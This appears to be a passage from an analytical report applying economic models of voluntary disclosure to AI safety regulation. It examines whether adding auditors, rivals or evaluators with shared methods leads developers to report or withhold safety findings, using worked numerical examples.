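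When all the sources are alike and behave alike, and there is a disclosure cost, adding a source must raise their common reporting threshold, so each reports less. If they all reported at least as much as before, each would face more evidence from the others and would then prefer to report less, which is a contradiction. In the example with a disclosure cost of 0.1, the threshold rises from 0.518 with one source to 0.531 with two and about 0.546 with three.

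### When a licence hangs on a cut-off

The results so far assume that a source's payoff rises linearly with the regulator's belief. Kartik and colleagues prove the result for no net cost more generally, for any source that always prefers the regulator to hold a higher belief. At the threshold, reporting and staying silent leave the regulator with the same belief, so further evidence affects both cases in the same way. The results for disclosure and concealment costs depend more on linearity.

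Proposition 8 examines whether these results hold when the source's payoff is a power of the regulator's belief. They hold if the payoff grows like the square root of belief, so that each gain in belief is worth less than the one before, though the result for concealment costs is proved only for small costs. They reverse if the source is strongly averse to beliefs near zero, as when its payoff is −1 divided by the square of the belief. A second source then leads it to report more under a disclosure cost and less under a concealment cost. Such a source cares most about the worst case, in which the second source reveals damning evidence. Under a disclosure cost, silence leaves the regulator with a lower belief than reporting would, so damning evidence would do more harm. Reporting therefore insures the source against that evidence, and the insurance is worth more when there is more evidence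 to come. Under a concealment cost, silence leaves the regulator with the higher belief, so the source insures itself by hiding its finding.

If a licence requires a fixed level of belief, the developer's payoff jumps at that level and is flat everywhere else, unlike a payoff that is a power of belief, which varies smoothly. In 2019 Kartik and colleagues noted that a yes-or-no decision makes payoffs non-linear, and Proposition 8 does not cover this case.

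In an invented example, the regulator grants a licence if it puts the probability that the AI model is safe at 0.6 or more. The licence is worth 1 to the developer, whose findings are as in the running example. Any auditor always publishes the result of a pass-or-fail test that is right three times in four. A pass triples the odds that the model is safe, so a belief of at least 1/3 rises to at least 0.6. A failure divides the odds by three, so the belief stays at 0.6 or above only if it was at least 0.818 before the test. If the developer stays silent, the regulator's belief is between 0.41 and 0.5.

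When the disclosure cost is 0.1 and there is no auditor, a developer that stays silent never gets the licence, so it reports every finding of 0.6 or more. With the auditor, a silent developer gets the licence if its AI model passes. Reporting a finding of 0.7 would lead to the same outcome, so the developer stays silent to avoid the cost. It now reports only findings of at least 0.818. The linear theory predicts a shift in this direction, but this one is far larger than any in the table.

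If a concealment cost of 0.1 replaces the disclosure cost, a developer without an auditor reports every finding, however bad, because hiding one has a cost and no benefit. With the auditor, a developer whose finding is below 1/3 would lose the licence for certain by reporting it. If it hides the finding, the AI model has at least a one-in-four chance of passing the test. That chance is worth more than the concealment cost, so the developer hides the finding. The auditor therefore raises the threshold from 0 to 1/3, which is the opposite of what the linear theory predicts.

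Under a stricter cut-off, adding an auditor can lead the developer to report more findings, reversing the other result. If the regulator requires a belief of 0.8, a lone developer with a disclosure cost of 0.1 reports only findings of at least 0.8. With the auditor, a pass is enough to meet the cut-off if the developer's report has already raised the regulator's belief to at least 0.571, but not if the developer stayed silent. Findings between 0.571 and 0.8 therefore become worth reporting.

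When the cut-off is sharp and well known, the effect of an added source depends on both whether reporting or hiding carries the net cost and whether a favourable message from that source could win a licence for a developer that stays silent. If the developer instead thinks the cut-off is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, the linear payoff is exactly right, because the developer's chance of a licence equals the regulator's belief.

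### When each developer reports on its own model

The theory also assumes that all sources report on the same question. An auditor or a government institute that tests the developer's AI model meets this condition, but a second developer usually doesn't, because it tests and reports on its own model.

The regulator can still learn something about the first model from a second developer's report if the two models have similar designs or safeguards. Suppose the second developer's message bears on the first model only through what it reveals about the second. Let ρ be the correlation, in the regulator's judgment, between the safety of the two models. The D that matters to the first developer is then ρ² times the D that the message has for the second model, so a correlation of 0.5 reduces D by three quarters. In the running example, D falls from 0.11 to about 0.03, and the threshold under a disclosure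 cost of 0.1 rises only from 0.518 to about 0.521. If the safety of the two models is unrelated, the second developer has no effect through this channel. The theory therefore applies more to adding an auditor than to adding a developer, unless the developers report on something they have in common, such as whether a safeguard they all use can be broken.

Developers with separate models can also influence each other by competing to be chosen. *Competitive Information Disclosure by Multiple Senders* (Au and Kawai, 2020) studies sources that each provide information about their own proposal to an audience that will pick one. Each source discloses more as the number of competitors grows, and with infinitely many it discloses everything. These sources choose in advance what information to produce, rather than whether to hide a result they already have, so this finding doesn't directly contradict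 findings about hiding results. The setup fits two developers bidding for the same government contract better than two developers seeking a regulator's approval, because a regulator that can approve both of their AI models, or neither, gives them no such reason to outdo each other.

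## Can an added auditor leave the regulator worse informed?

When reporting leaves the reporting party worse off on balance, adding an auditor gives the regulator the auditor's own report but also leads the developer to report less. The regulator ends up worse informed only if it loses more information from the developer than it gains from the auditor.

To compare the two, Kartik and colleagues consider a regulator that chooses an action between 0 and 1. An action of 0 could stand for banning the AI model, 1 for releasing it without conditions, and values in between for stricter or milder restrictions. The right action is 1 if the model is safe and 0 if it is unsafe, and the regulator's loss is the squared distance between its action and the right one. The regulator minimizes its expected loss by setting its action equal to its belief (the probability it assigns to the model being safe),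 which makes the expected loss belief × (1 − belief). This is 0 when the regulator is certain either way and reaches its maximum of 0.25 when it thinks the two cases are equally likely.

The paper's Corollary 1 shows that the regulator is strictly better off with two sources than with one if sources face a concealment cost or no net cost either way, because it gets a second message and the first source reports at least as much as before. If sources face a disclosure cost, the regulator may be better or worse off with two.

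The concealment result assumes that the penalty for hiding a finding is fixed. In a 2012 model by Carlin, Davies and Iannaccone, more competition leads to less disclosure. Kartik and colleagues attribute this to the penalty for concealment, which in that model shrinks when other sources disclose more.

In the running example with evenly spread findings, the indirect loss from the sources disclosing less is tiny. With a disclosure cost of 0.1, a lone developer reduces the regulator's expected loss from 0.25 to 0.2240. If a second source with the same interests joined and both kept the threshold of 0.518, the expected loss would fall to 0.2006. But both raise their thresholds to 0.531, which makes it 0.2007. The direct gain is about 200 times the indirect loss. The sources withhold few additional findings, and these are only about 0.11 above what the regulator infers from silence. A second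 source can do harm only if it causes a large group of findings to be withheld at once.

### An example in which two sources are worse than one

Kartik and colleagues construct such a case in their Example 1. The prior probability that the AI model is safe is 1/2, and an evaluation can produce one of four findings. A finding of 1 proves that the model is safe and a finding of 0 proves that it is unsafe, while 0.7 only suggests that it is safe and 0.3 only suggests that it is unsafe.

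| Finding | Chance if the model is safe | Chance if it is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 0% |
| 0.7 | 49% | 21% |
| 0.3 | 21% | 49% |
| 0 | 0% | 30% |

Each source has a finding with probability 0.8. Disclosing a finding is as bad for a developer as losing 36% of the distance between proven danger and proven safety.

A lone developer never reports a finding of 0.3 or 0, because the cost of reporting exceeds anything it could gain. Suppose the regulator expects the developer to report the other two findings.

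1. The developer is silent with probability 0.368 if the model is safe and 0.832 if it is unsafe. The silence belief is therefore 0.368 ÷ (0.368 + 0.832), or 0.307.
2. Reporting 0.7 yields 0.7 − 0.36 = 0.34, which is more than 0.307, so the developer reports it. It also reports a finding of 1.
3. The regulator hears nothing 60 percent of the time, hears 0.7 in 28 percent of cases and hears 1 in 12 percent. Its expected loss is 0.6 × 0.307 × 0.693 + 0.28 × 0.7 × 0.3 + 0, which is 0.1864.

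Now suppose there is also a rival that wants the model held back and has the same chance of a finding and the same cost. It always reports proof of danger, since that is worth more to it than the cost. Suppose also that the regulator still expects the developer with a finding of 0.7 to report.

The developer gives a probability of 0.3 to the model being unsafe, so it expects the rival to report proof of danger only 7.2 percent of the time. In the other 92.8 percent, the rival's silence raises the regulator's belief that the model is safe from 0.307 to 0.368. On average, the developer expects that belief to be 0.3414 if it stays silent and still only 0.34 if it reports, so it withholds the finding.

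The margin is small, but it widens once the regulator understands what the developer is doing. Silence may now conceal a reassuring finding, so the regulator treats silence less harshly. The rival reasons the same way in reverse and withholds 0.3. When neither source reports, the regulator's belief is 0.5, and a developer holding 0.7 expects 0.464 from silence.

The regulator receives only the conclusive findings. It gets one 24 percent of the time, and otherwise its estimate stays at 0.5, so its expected loss is 0.76 × 0.25 = 0.19. That is worse than the 0.1864 it had with the developer alone, even though the two sources want opposite things.

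If both sources had kept reporting their two favourable findings, the regulator's loss would have been 0.145. The rival's evidence therefore reduces the loss by 0.041, but the two sources also stop reporting some findings, which raises it by 0.045.

Whether a net harm of 0.004 is negligible depends on what the reader of the reports has to decide. Suppose a hospital reads the same reports and must accept or reject the model, and wrongly accepting it is as bad as wrongly rejecting it. The hospital would decide wrongly 27 percent of the time with the developer alone and 38 percent of the time with both the developer and the auditor, because with both it would usually have no evidence on which to base its decision.

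Adding a second source can also leave the regulator worse informed when both sources have the same interests. Kartik and colleagues give an example in which the suggestive findings are 0.8 and 0.2, each source has a finding with probability 0.4, and reporting lowers a source's payoff by 0.385. Calculating the outcome from these parameters shows that a lone developer reports the 0.8 finding, but two developers both withhold it, and the regulator's loss rises from 0.216 to 0.218.

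These examples show that harm is possible, not that it is likely. Both have a high disclosure cost and findings bunched at a few values, so a slight change in incentives removes a whole class of reports. Real evaluations might produce such bunching if companies reported only broad risk grades. Kartik and colleagues note that a version with continuous findings would give the same result.

The comparison also starts from the best outcome with a lone developer. Example 1 has a worse outcome, in which the regulator expects a lone developer to withhold 0.7. The silence belief is then 0.432, and the developer withholds it. The regulator's loss is 0.216, and adding the rival reduces it to 0.19. Kartik and colleagues compare the best outcomes in each case, but Bertomeu and colleagues argued that the outcome with the least disclosure is the most plausible. If Bertomeu and colleagues are right, the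 rival in this example helps the regulator.

### When cheaper reporting backfires

Example 2 changes one number, raising the disclosure cost from 0.36 to 0.38 for both sources. This can make the regulator better off.

Suppose the rival has proof of danger and the developer reports any finding of 0.7 or 1. If the rival stays silent, there is a 16.8 percent chance that the developer has a misleading finding of 0.7 and reports it, which puts the regulator's belief at 0.7. Otherwise the developer is silent too, and the belief is 0.307. The regulator's belief therefore averages 0.373 when the rival is silent. Reporting the proof would lower it to 0, so the rival would gain 0.373. That gain exceeds a reporting cost of 0.36 but not one of 0.38, so at the higher cost the rival never reports anything.

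The developer is then in the same position as if it were alone. Reporting 0.7 yields 0.32, which still beats 0.307, so it reports again. The regulator's loss returns to 0.1864.

In reverse, the example shows how a reform can fail. Suppose a regulator simplifies its forms, and everybody's reporting cost falls from 0.38 to 0.36. The rival starts to report proof of danger, but the developer stops reporting suggestive evidence of safety, and the regulator knows less than before. With a lone developer, the same reform could not have left the regulator knowing less, if we again compare best outcomes.

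A larger cut, to a cost of 0.31, allows an outcome in which each source reports both of its favourable findings and the loss drops to 0.145. The small cut does not always increase the loss, because at a cost of 0.38 it is also possible that both sources report only conclusive findings, which already leaves the regulator with a loss of 0.19.

Information from a source other than the rival can have the same effect. Suppose the regulator in Example 1 had no rival to hear from but ran its own test, which caught 24 percent of unsafe models and never flagged a safe one. The developer would withhold 0.7 for the same reason, and the regulator's loss would again be 0.19. Kartik and colleagues conclude that a regulator in this position may prefer to commit in advance not to collect such evidence, even if it is free. That would be an odd policy for a safety regulator, and the case for it disappears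 if the regulator's own test is good enough, because a test that revealed the truth would make the developer's silence irrelevant.

### Sources may also test less

So far, each source's chance of having a finding has been fixed. In practice, developers and auditors choose how much to test, and an added source can change how much the others test even when it doesn't affect what they disclose.

*Investment in concealable information by biased experts* (Kartik, Lee and Suen, 2017) models sources that choose how much to invest in evidence before deciding what to reveal. In this model, adding sources, whether like-minded or opposed, weakens each source's incentive to invest. The regulator can therefore be better off with a few well-informed sources than with many poorly informed ones, and may do best with only one.

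A developer benefits from a test only if it produces a finding worth reporting. The benefit is the difference between the belief that the finding justifies and the regulator's belief when the developer stays silent. When other sources also report, the developer expects their evidence to remove part of that difference anyway. If reporting has no net cost, the value of a test falls by exactly D, the share of the regulator's remaining uncertainty that the other sources' messages remove. In the running example, a second source with the same interests lowers the value of a test by about 11 percent, and an auditor that always reports lowers it by about a third.

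How much testing disappears depends on what testing costs and on why the developer does it. A developer that needs the results to fix its own product would presumably run most of the tests anyway. An auditor or a rival may test mainly to persuade the regulator.

This weakens the reassuring half of Corollary 1, which takes the amount of testing as given. An earlier working paper, *Investment in Concealable Information* (Xu and Suen, 2012), showed that two sources can be worse than one even with a concealment cost. In its model, a test gives a good or bad result, and the regulator cannot see how hard a source tried to get one. Suppose a result is right nine times in ten, hiding a bad result costs 0.1, and the cost of testing rises with the square of the chance of getting a result, reaching 0.125 when a result is certain.

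A lone developer then always gets a result and reports it. If it did not test, it would have no result to report, and the regulator would suspect the worst and settle at 0.2. By testing and reporting whatever it finds, the developer gets 0.5 on average. The regulator's expected loss is 0.09.

Once a rival with opposed interests is added, testing so thoroughly is no longer worth the money. If the rival always tested and reported, a developer that had skipped its own test would expect the regulator to end up at about 0.45, because the rival's evidence would correct most of the unfounded suspicion. In the solution to Xu and Suen's equations for these numbers, each source gets a result only 72 percent of the time and hides every result unfavourable to it. The regulator's loss rises from 0.09 to 0.118.

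The extra hiding results from the reduced testing. If the amount of testing is held fixed, a second source makes the first hide less, as in the later theory. But a regulator that knows its sources test less often is more likely to believe that a silent source has found nothing, which makes hiding more attractive. Xu and Suen show that either effect can be larger.

Higher penalties can leave the regulator worse informed in the same way. If the penalty for hiding a bad result doubles to 0.2, the lone developer gets a result only 80 percent of the time and hides half of the bad ones, and the regulator's loss is 0.138. Xu and Suen prove that raising this penalty always reduces testing in their model. When the cost of testing is quadratic, as here, raising the penalty also never reduces the share of bad results that a lone source hides.

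In the extreme case, a rule forces a source to reveal every test result. The regulator's belief then stays the same on average, so a source that cares only about that belief gains nothing from testing. Xu and Suen cite two studies that apply this idea. Shavell (1994) found that buyers and sellers acquire more information before a sale if disclosure is voluntary than if it is mandatory. Dahm, Gonzales and Porteiro (2009) found that forcing drug companies to publish trial results can deter them from running the trials. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) notes that Friehe and Schulte (2026) studied how mandatory and voluntary disclosure of product risks affect testing.

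A regulator can avoid much of this problem by requiring the developer to run the test as well as report the results. But it then has to judge whether the developer tested properly, since a cursory evaluation would satisfy a bare requirement to test and is less likely to find anything alarming.

### Models in which more sources help

Other economists have reached more favourable conclusions about competition. In *Bayesian persuasion with multiple senders and rich signal spaces* (2016), a companion to their *Competition in Persuasion* (2017), Gentzkow and Kamenica study sources that start with no private information and choose which tests to run. Tests are free, and a source can design any test, including one whose errors match those of another source's test. The regulator sees which tests each source has run, but each source then sees its own results privately and can withhold them.

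In this setting, each source can add to what the others reveal but cannot remove any of it. An outcome cannot last if some source would prefer a more informative one, because that source could bring it about alone. Gentzkow and Kamenica show that adding sources, preventing collusion, or making the sources' interests less alike never makes the set of possible outcomes less informative. If two sources have exactly opposed interests and their payoffs are sufficiently non-linear, the regulator always learns everything.

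Gentzkow and Kamenica's theorem is less informative about the sources in Kartik and colleagues' model, whose payoffs are linear in the regulator's belief. More information doesn't change such a source's expected payoff, so by the theorem's criterion every outcome is possible, including one in which nobody tests anything.

The models also differ in what the regulator can infer from silence and in how much of a burden reporting is. When the regulator knows which tests a source has run, the source cannot pretend to have no finding, and the unraveling argument of Grossman and Milgrom applies. A public register of planned evaluations would give an AI regulator some of that knowledge. It would not be enough for full disclosure if reporting were a net burden, because a source would then withhold some findings even when the regulator knew it had them. The assumption that reporting is no burden therefore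 matters most for whether a source cuts back its disclosure, and the same assumption about testing matters most for whether it cuts back its testing.

The case for adversarial procedures in court rests on similar assumptions. Shin (1998) found that two biased parties serve a judge better than one unbiased investigator. Xu and Suen attribute this partly to the judge getting two pieces of evidence instead of one, in a model where the quality of each party's information is fixed. If the parties have to pay for their evidence, two biased sources can be worse than one biased source, and so worse than one unbiased source.

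Milgrom and Roberts's 1986 model, which began this line of work, relies on another assumption, that all informed sources hold the same information. A developer that hides a bad result then faces a rival that has the same result and wants it known. If their findings are independent, the rival may have no result, or one that suggests the opposite, so the regulator cannot rely on it to disclose what the developer left out.

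## Does the result hold when evaluators share a method?

The results so far on adding a source assume that the sources' findings are independent. This assumption probably fails when two evaluators run the same test. If the test misses a dangerous ability when the developer runs it, it may well miss that ability again when the auditor does.

Kartik and colleagues write that a general analysis of such overlap appears intractable. Their appendix considers the limiting case of a *shared finding*, where every source with a finding has the same one. They work this case out when there is no net cost, but give only partial results when there is one.

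The running example can fill some of the gaps. Each source still has the finding half the time, whether or not the other has it. The figures are new calculations, not results from the paper. Unless stated otherwise, they describe symmetric equilibria, in which both sources follow the same rule, or mirror-image rules if their interests are opposed.

### Where the proof breaks down

The proof for independent findings requires the developer and the regulator to agree on how reliable the auditor's evidence will be. If the developer and the auditor share a method, a developer that stays silent knows something about the auditor's finding that the regulator doesn't.

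A developer acting alone with no net cost would use a threshold of 0.414. If its finding is exactly 0.414, adding an auditor with an independent finding would leave the developer indifferent between reporting and staying silent.

Now suppose the finding is shared, and the auditor has the same interests and threshold as the developer. The developer knows that any finding the auditor has is also 0.414. If the developer stays silent, half the time the auditor reports 0.414. The other half, the regulator hears nothing from either, and its belief drops to 0.338. The developer therefore expects an average belief of 0.376 if it stays silent and 0.414 if it reports, so it reports.

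The developer withholds its finding of 0.414 if the auditor is replaced by a rival that wants the model held back and reports every finding up to 0.586. If the rival has the same finding, it reports it, and the regulator's belief becomes 0.414. If the rival doesn't have it, the regulator hears nothing from either source, and its belief stays at 0.5 because the two have opposite aims. The developer therefore expects a belief of 0.457 if it stays silent, which is higher than the 0.414 it would get by disclosing.

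So when evaluators share a method, a second source changes what the first one reports even with no net cost, and whether the first reports more or less depends on whose side the second is on. With independent findings, a second source had no effect when there was no net cost, and it did not matter whose side it was on.

The general condition looks much like the old one. Let η be the regulator's belief when neither source reports, and let x be the chance that the other source reports the shared finding s. Reporting yields s − c. Silence yields s with probability x and η otherwise. A source is therefore indifferent when

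s − η = c ÷ (1 − x)

With independent findings, the right-hand side was c ÷ (1 − D), where D was the share of the regulator's uncertainty that the second source removed. The second source magnifies the cost c in both cases, but a second source with the same finding also changes η, even when c is zero.

### Two sources that want the same thing

When two sources have the same interests, silence from both looks worse to the regulator than silence from one. If both use the same threshold, the regulator hears nothing about a finding above it only when neither source has it, which happens a quarter of the time. The pair therefore behaves like one source that has a finding three quarters of the time. With no net cost, the threshold falls from 0.414 to 0.333. Kartik and colleagues show that, in this case, each source always discloses more than it would alone and the regulator is always better off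 with both.

If disclosure has a cost, free-riding also matters when evaluators share a method, though it did not explain the result for independent findings. The auditor's report would give the regulator exactly the same information as the developer's, so the developer may prefer to let the auditor bear the cost.

Suppose the disclosure cost is 0.1. If the auditor never reports findings of a given size, x is zero, and the developer reports them if they are at least 0.1 above η. If the auditor always reports them when it can, x is one half, and the developer reports them only if they are at least 0.2 above η. For findings between those two points, the developer and auditor can't both always report, because each would prefer to leave it to the other. They also can't both stay silent, because each would then prefer to report.

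In the symmetric equilibrium, each source reports such a finding with a probability that leaves the other indifferent:

probability of reporting = 2 − 2c ÷ (s − η)

The belief η must in turn be correct given this behaviour, which leads to

η = (−1 + √(4 + 24c² ln 2)) ÷ 3

At a cost of 0.1, η is 0.347. Neither source reports a finding below 0.447, and both report any finding above 0.547. Between those values, they sometimes report. For example, a source with a finding of 0.497 has a two-in-three chance of reporting it.

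Overall, a source with a finding reports it 51 percent of the time, compared with 48 percent for a lone developer. If the developer and the auditor merged, neither could free-ride by leaving reporting to the other. The merged source would have a finding three quarters of the time and would report 56 percent of its findings. Its silence would be more damning than a lone developer's because it would be more likely to have a finding, and this effect raises reporting from 48 to 56 percent. Free-riding between separate sources lowers it to 51 percent.

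When the disclosure cost is 0.2, free-riding outweighs the opposing effect. A lone developer reports 37 percent of its findings, the merged source would report 44 percent, and two separate sources report 34 percent each. The two effects cancel at a disclosure cost of about 0.15. So when sources have the same interests and share a finding, an added source reduces the others' reporting only if the disclosure cost is high enough.

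The regulator still does better with two sources at either cost, because it has two chances to hear the same finding. At a cost of 0.2, its expected loss (measured as in the previous section) is 0.2253 with one source and 0.2105 with two.

Equilibria can also be lopsided. At a cost of 0.1, the developer might report everything above 0.448 while the auditor reports only findings above 0.548. The auditor leaves the findings in between to the developer, who knows that nobody else will report them. A lone source would use a threshold of 0.518, so here the developer reports more than it would alone and the auditor reports less. Which of them reports more depends on what everyone expects, which the theory doesn't determine.

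Under a concealment cost, both forces lead to more reporting. As before, the regulator infers worse findings when two sources are silent than when one is. Hiding a finding also works only if the other source doesn't report it. If the concealment cost is 0.1 and the auditor reports every bad finding it has, the developer's attempt to hide one fails half the time but incurs the cost every time, so the developer hides only findings at least 0.2 below η. If the auditor also hides the finding, the developer hides it when it is at least 0.1 below η.

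For findings between 0.163 and 0.241, each source wants to do whatever the other does, so any common threshold in that range is an equilibrium. Even the highest is well below a lone developer's threshold of 0.318, so the result for concealment costs still holds. The effect is several times larger than with independent findings, where the threshold fell only to 0.306.

### Two sources that want opposite things

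When a rival has the same finding as the developer, the developer's silence looks less suspicious to the regulator. The rival would have reported a bad finding, so its silence is some evidence that the developer isn't hiding one.

Kartik and colleagues prove in Proposition 6 that, with no net cost, two opponents who share a finding each disclose strictly less than they would alone. In the running example, the regulator's belief is 0.5 by symmetry when both are silent. The developer's threshold rises from 0.414 to 0.500, and the rival reports only findings below 0.500.

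A disclosure cost adds to this effect. The developer discloses only findings that exceed 0.5 by at least that cost, so at a cost of 0.1 its threshold is 0.600, compared with 0.518 when it is alone and 0.529 when it faces an opponent with an independent finding. The entire increase comes from the regulator interpreting silence more leniently. Free-riding plays no part, because the opponent would never report a finding good enough for the developer to want it known.

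In the running example with no net cost, no regulator would be better off with only one source. Kartik and colleagues infer from Proposition 6 that some decision-makers would be, but the proposition is about how much each source discloses, not how much the regulator learns. With a lone developer, each finding above 0.414 reaches the regulator half the time, and findings below 0.414 are never reported. When the rival is there too, every finding reaches the regulator half the time, from one source or the other. The regulator therefore gains the findings below 0.414 and receives those above it just as often, and its expected loss falls from 0.2239 to 0.2083.

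With no net cost, the inference would hold only if the two sources differed in how often they have the finding and the decision-maker cared about the finding itself, not just about whether the model is safe. With a disclosure cost of 0.1, the regulator loses the findings between 0.518 and 0.600, but it gains those below 0.4, and its expected loss falls from 0.2240 to 0.2087.

Under a concealment cost, the two effects work in opposite directions. The rival's silence still makes the developer's silence look better, which favours hiding. But a rival that has a bad finding will report it, so the developer may incur the concealment cost without benefiting from it. With a concealment cost of 0.1, the developer's threshold is 0.300, compared with 0.318 alone, so the rival makes it report slightly more. With a cost of 0.05, the threshold is 0.400, compared with 0.365 alone, so the rival makes it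 report less. The direction of the effect changes at a cost of one twelfth, or about 0.083. Kartik and colleagues also find that the general comparison is ambiguous.

### An auditor that reads the developer's own results

The results so far assume that the developer or the auditor might have the finding when the other doesn't. An auditor that works from the developer's test records has the finding exactly when the developer does. If the two sources have the same interests, this removes the reason they reported more, because the regulator learns nothing further about whether the finding exists from the second source's silence. With no net cost, the threshold is therefore 0.414 again.

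Free-riding becomes much stronger, because a developer with a finding knows that the auditor has it too. At a disclosure cost of 0.1, each source reports only 30 percent of its findings in the symmetric equilibrium, compared with 48 percent for a developer alone. The regulator hears about the finding less often than it would with the developer alone, and its expected loss rises from 0.2240 to 0.2266. In an asymmetric equilibrium, one source does all the reporting, and the regulator is exactly as well informed as it would be with that source alone.

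This is a simpler way for harm to arise than in the previous section's examples with independent findings, where harm required bunched findings and much higher costs.

A concealment cost has the opposite effect. If the auditor reports everything it sees in the developer's records, the developer gains nothing by hiding a finding and still bears the cost, so full disclosure is an equilibrium however small the cost is. But with a cost of 0.1, any common threshold from 0 up to the lone developer's 0.318 is an equilibrium, so two sources that expect each other to hide bad findings can go on doing so.

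### All the cases side by side

The table gives the share of its findings that a source reports. Because findings are evenly spread, a source with a threshold of 0.518 reports 48.2 percent of its findings.

| Sources | c = −0.1 (concealment cost) | c = 0 | c = 0.1 (disclosure cost) | c = 0.2 (disclosure cost) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer alone | 68.2% | 58.6% | 48.2% | 37.2% |
| Independent findings, same interests | 69.4% | 58.6% | 46.9% | 34.5% |
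| Independent findings, opposed interests | 69.2% | 58.6% | 47.1% | 35.0% |
| Shared finding, same interests | 75.9–83.7% | 66.7% | 51.4% | 33.6% |
| Shared finding, opposed interests | 70.0% | 50.0% | 40.0% | 30.0% |
| Shared finding, same interests, both always have it or neither does | 68.2–100% | 58.6% | 29.6% | 14.4% |

An added source never reduces reporting at a concealment cost of 0.1, but reduces it in every row at a disclosure cost of 0.2. The simple rule about which cost dominates is therefore fairly accurate when the net cost is large. When the net cost is small, the sources' interests matter more than the sign of the cost. An added ally with a shared finding usually increases reporting, and an added opponent usually reduces it.

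In this table, a second source changes the share by no more than three percentage points when findings are independent, but often by eight points or more when the finding is shared. The direction of the change differs less between the two cases than its size does.

### Should the second source be an ally or an opponent?

A regulator that can choose its auditor may want to know what aims the auditor should have. Bhattacharya and Mukherjee (2013), in *Strategic information revelation when experts compete to influence*, examined this for experts who either know the best decision or know nothing, and who can pretend to know nothing but cannot misreport what they know. They found that the best panel can consist of experts who all want the same thing. They also found that a decision-maker should always prefer experts with extreme aims to moderate ones, and that better-informed experts are not necessarily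 better for the decision-maker. The model has no reporting cost, and its version with extreme experts is essentially the shared-finding case with c = 0.

The running example shows why an ally can be the better choice. With opposed sources and no net cost, exactly one source is willing to report each finding, so it reaches the regulator half the time. With two sources that both want the model released, no finding below 0.333 reaches the regulator, but each finding above 0.333 does so three quarters of the time. The regulator's expected loss is 0.2037 with the two allies and 0.2083 with the two opponents.

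Bhattacharya, Goltsman and Mukherjee (2017), in *On the Optimality of Diverse Expert Panels in Persuasion Games*, asked how the result changes when experts tend to be informed, or uninformed, at the same time. In one of their cases, two experts run the same kind of test on the same data. If the data are unsuitable, both tests fail, which is one form of shared blind spot between evaluators. If the data are suitable, each test succeeds or fails independently.

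Their Proposition 2 shows that there is always a cut-off correlation below which two experts with the same aim are better for the decision-maker, and above which two experts with opposite aims are better. The correlation doesn't affect how useful an opposed pair is, because only one of them would report any given finding. In a like-minded pair, the second expert is useful only when the first has no finding, and if the correlation is high, the second is unlikely to have one either.

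In the running example, the regulator should prefer opponents once both evaluators lack the finding more than about 30 percent of the time, which is not far above the 25 percent expected if they are informed independently. A test environment that fails both evaluators about one time in six is enough to reach this cut-off, if each still has a finding half the time overall. When the auditor works from the developer's own results, the correlation is at its maximum and an opponent is clearly better. With a disclosure cost of 0.1, the regulator's expected loss in that case is 0.2087 with an opponent and 0.2266 with an ally.

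Bhattacharya and colleagues conclude that a decision-maker should generally not seek experts who differ in both their aims and their sources of information. They add that these differences are hard to separate in practice, since a person's training shapes both. An outside critic chosen to oppose the developer may also use different methods, and in their model this weakens the case for choosing someone with opposing aims.

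The preference for like-minded experts when information is uncorrelated holds if the possible findings are not too concentrated around one value and large mistakes are not too much worse than small ones. If three quarters of the probability lies in a narrow enough band around the middle, opponents are better even without correlation. A safety regulator may well regard large mistakes as far worse than small ones, which would also favour opponents.

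The experts also get their information without spending money or effort. Bhattacharya and colleagues note that if research required either, like-minded experts would be tempted to free-ride on each other's work, whereas experts with opposing views would not, because they report different findings. Finally, the experts in the main model never get a wrong answer. The conclusions still held in a simplified version with small errors, but Bhattacharya and colleagues could not prove the cut-off result for larger errors and relied on numerical calculations.

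### When the regulator should refuse to listen

*Strategic communication with reporting costs* (Emons and Fluet, 2019) shows that a decision-maker can gain by barring one of two opposed parties. In the model, both parties know the truth, each bears a cost if it reports, and the decision-maker wants its decision to match the truth. The motivating case is a court, but the model has the same structure as a shared finding with a disclosure cost.

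When both parties are present, the findings that neither reports fall in a band around the decision made when no one reports. One party's cost determines how far the band extends below that decision, and the other's determines how far it extends above. Competition keeps the band narrow, but most findings may fall within it. If the decision-maker bars one party, the unreported findings cover a wider range, but findings in that range may now be rare.

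In one of the paper's numerical cases, the findings are heavily skewed to one side and reporting costs each party 0.1. When the case is reversed to fit a developer and a rival, the average finding is 5/6, so most models look safe. If the regulator listens to both, only the rival ever reports. The developer doesn't report even an excellent finding, because the regulator already takes silence as a very good sign. If the regulator refuses to hear the rival, its belief after silence drops to 0.5, and the developer reports every finding above 0.6. The average squared distance between the regulator's belief and the finding falls from 0.0016 to 0.0006.

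That recommendation is awkward for AI safety because the findings that now go unreported are the alarming ones. A regulator that treats a model with a finding of 0.05 as if the finding were 0.5 could make a disastrous decision, but squared error gives this mistake little weight overall because it is rare. A regulator worried mainly about the rare dangerous model would want a different measure, and might well want to keep the rival.

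Emons and Fluet also consider parties that may lack the finding, and here the harm from a second source is easy to trace. Suppose findings are evenly spread. The developer always has the finding and bears a cost of 0.2 to report it, while the rival reports for free but only sometimes has the finding. (In the original the two roles are reversed, which makes no difference to the result.)

- Alone, the developer reports everything above 0.4, silence leaves the regulator at 0.2, and the average squared error is 0.0053.
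- If a rival that has the finding half the time joins in, its silence partly clears the developer. The belief after silence rises to 0.283, the developer reports only findings above 0.483, and the error rises to 0.0064.
- As the rival gets better informed, the error keeps rising. It peaks at 0.0133 when the rival has the finding about 94 percent of the time, at which point the developer has stopped reporting altogether.

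The regulator is better off with a rival than with the developer alone only if the rival almost always has the finding. In the running example, by contrast, the rival helped even though it made the developer more secretive. The results differ mainly because the developer in this case always has the finding, so the regulator could already infer a lot from its silence and had more to lose.

Barring one party works by putting the burden of proof on the other. Emons and Fluet show that a regulator could often do better still by announcing in advance how it will treat silence. If it could commit to treating a silent developer's model as certainly unsafe (a finding of zero), the lone developer in this case would report everything above 0.2, and the error would halve to 0.0027. This commitment would be hard to keep, because once the developer has stayed silent, the regulator knows that the average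 hidden finding is 0.1, not zero. The policy also penalizes developers that have no finding to report. Emons and Fluet point out that with no reporting costs, such commitments would be worthless in a model like Bhattacharya and Mukherjee's.

### Partial overlap

Real evaluators are more likely to share some of their method than all of it. They might use the same question set but elicit the model's abilities differently, or use different tests that miss the same kind of danger. Nobody has extended the theorem on disclosure costs and concealment costs to such cases. *Informational correlation and selective disclosure* (Gong, Shuai and Yang, 2023) addresses partly correlated information, but the question here also involves the costs of reporting and hiding.

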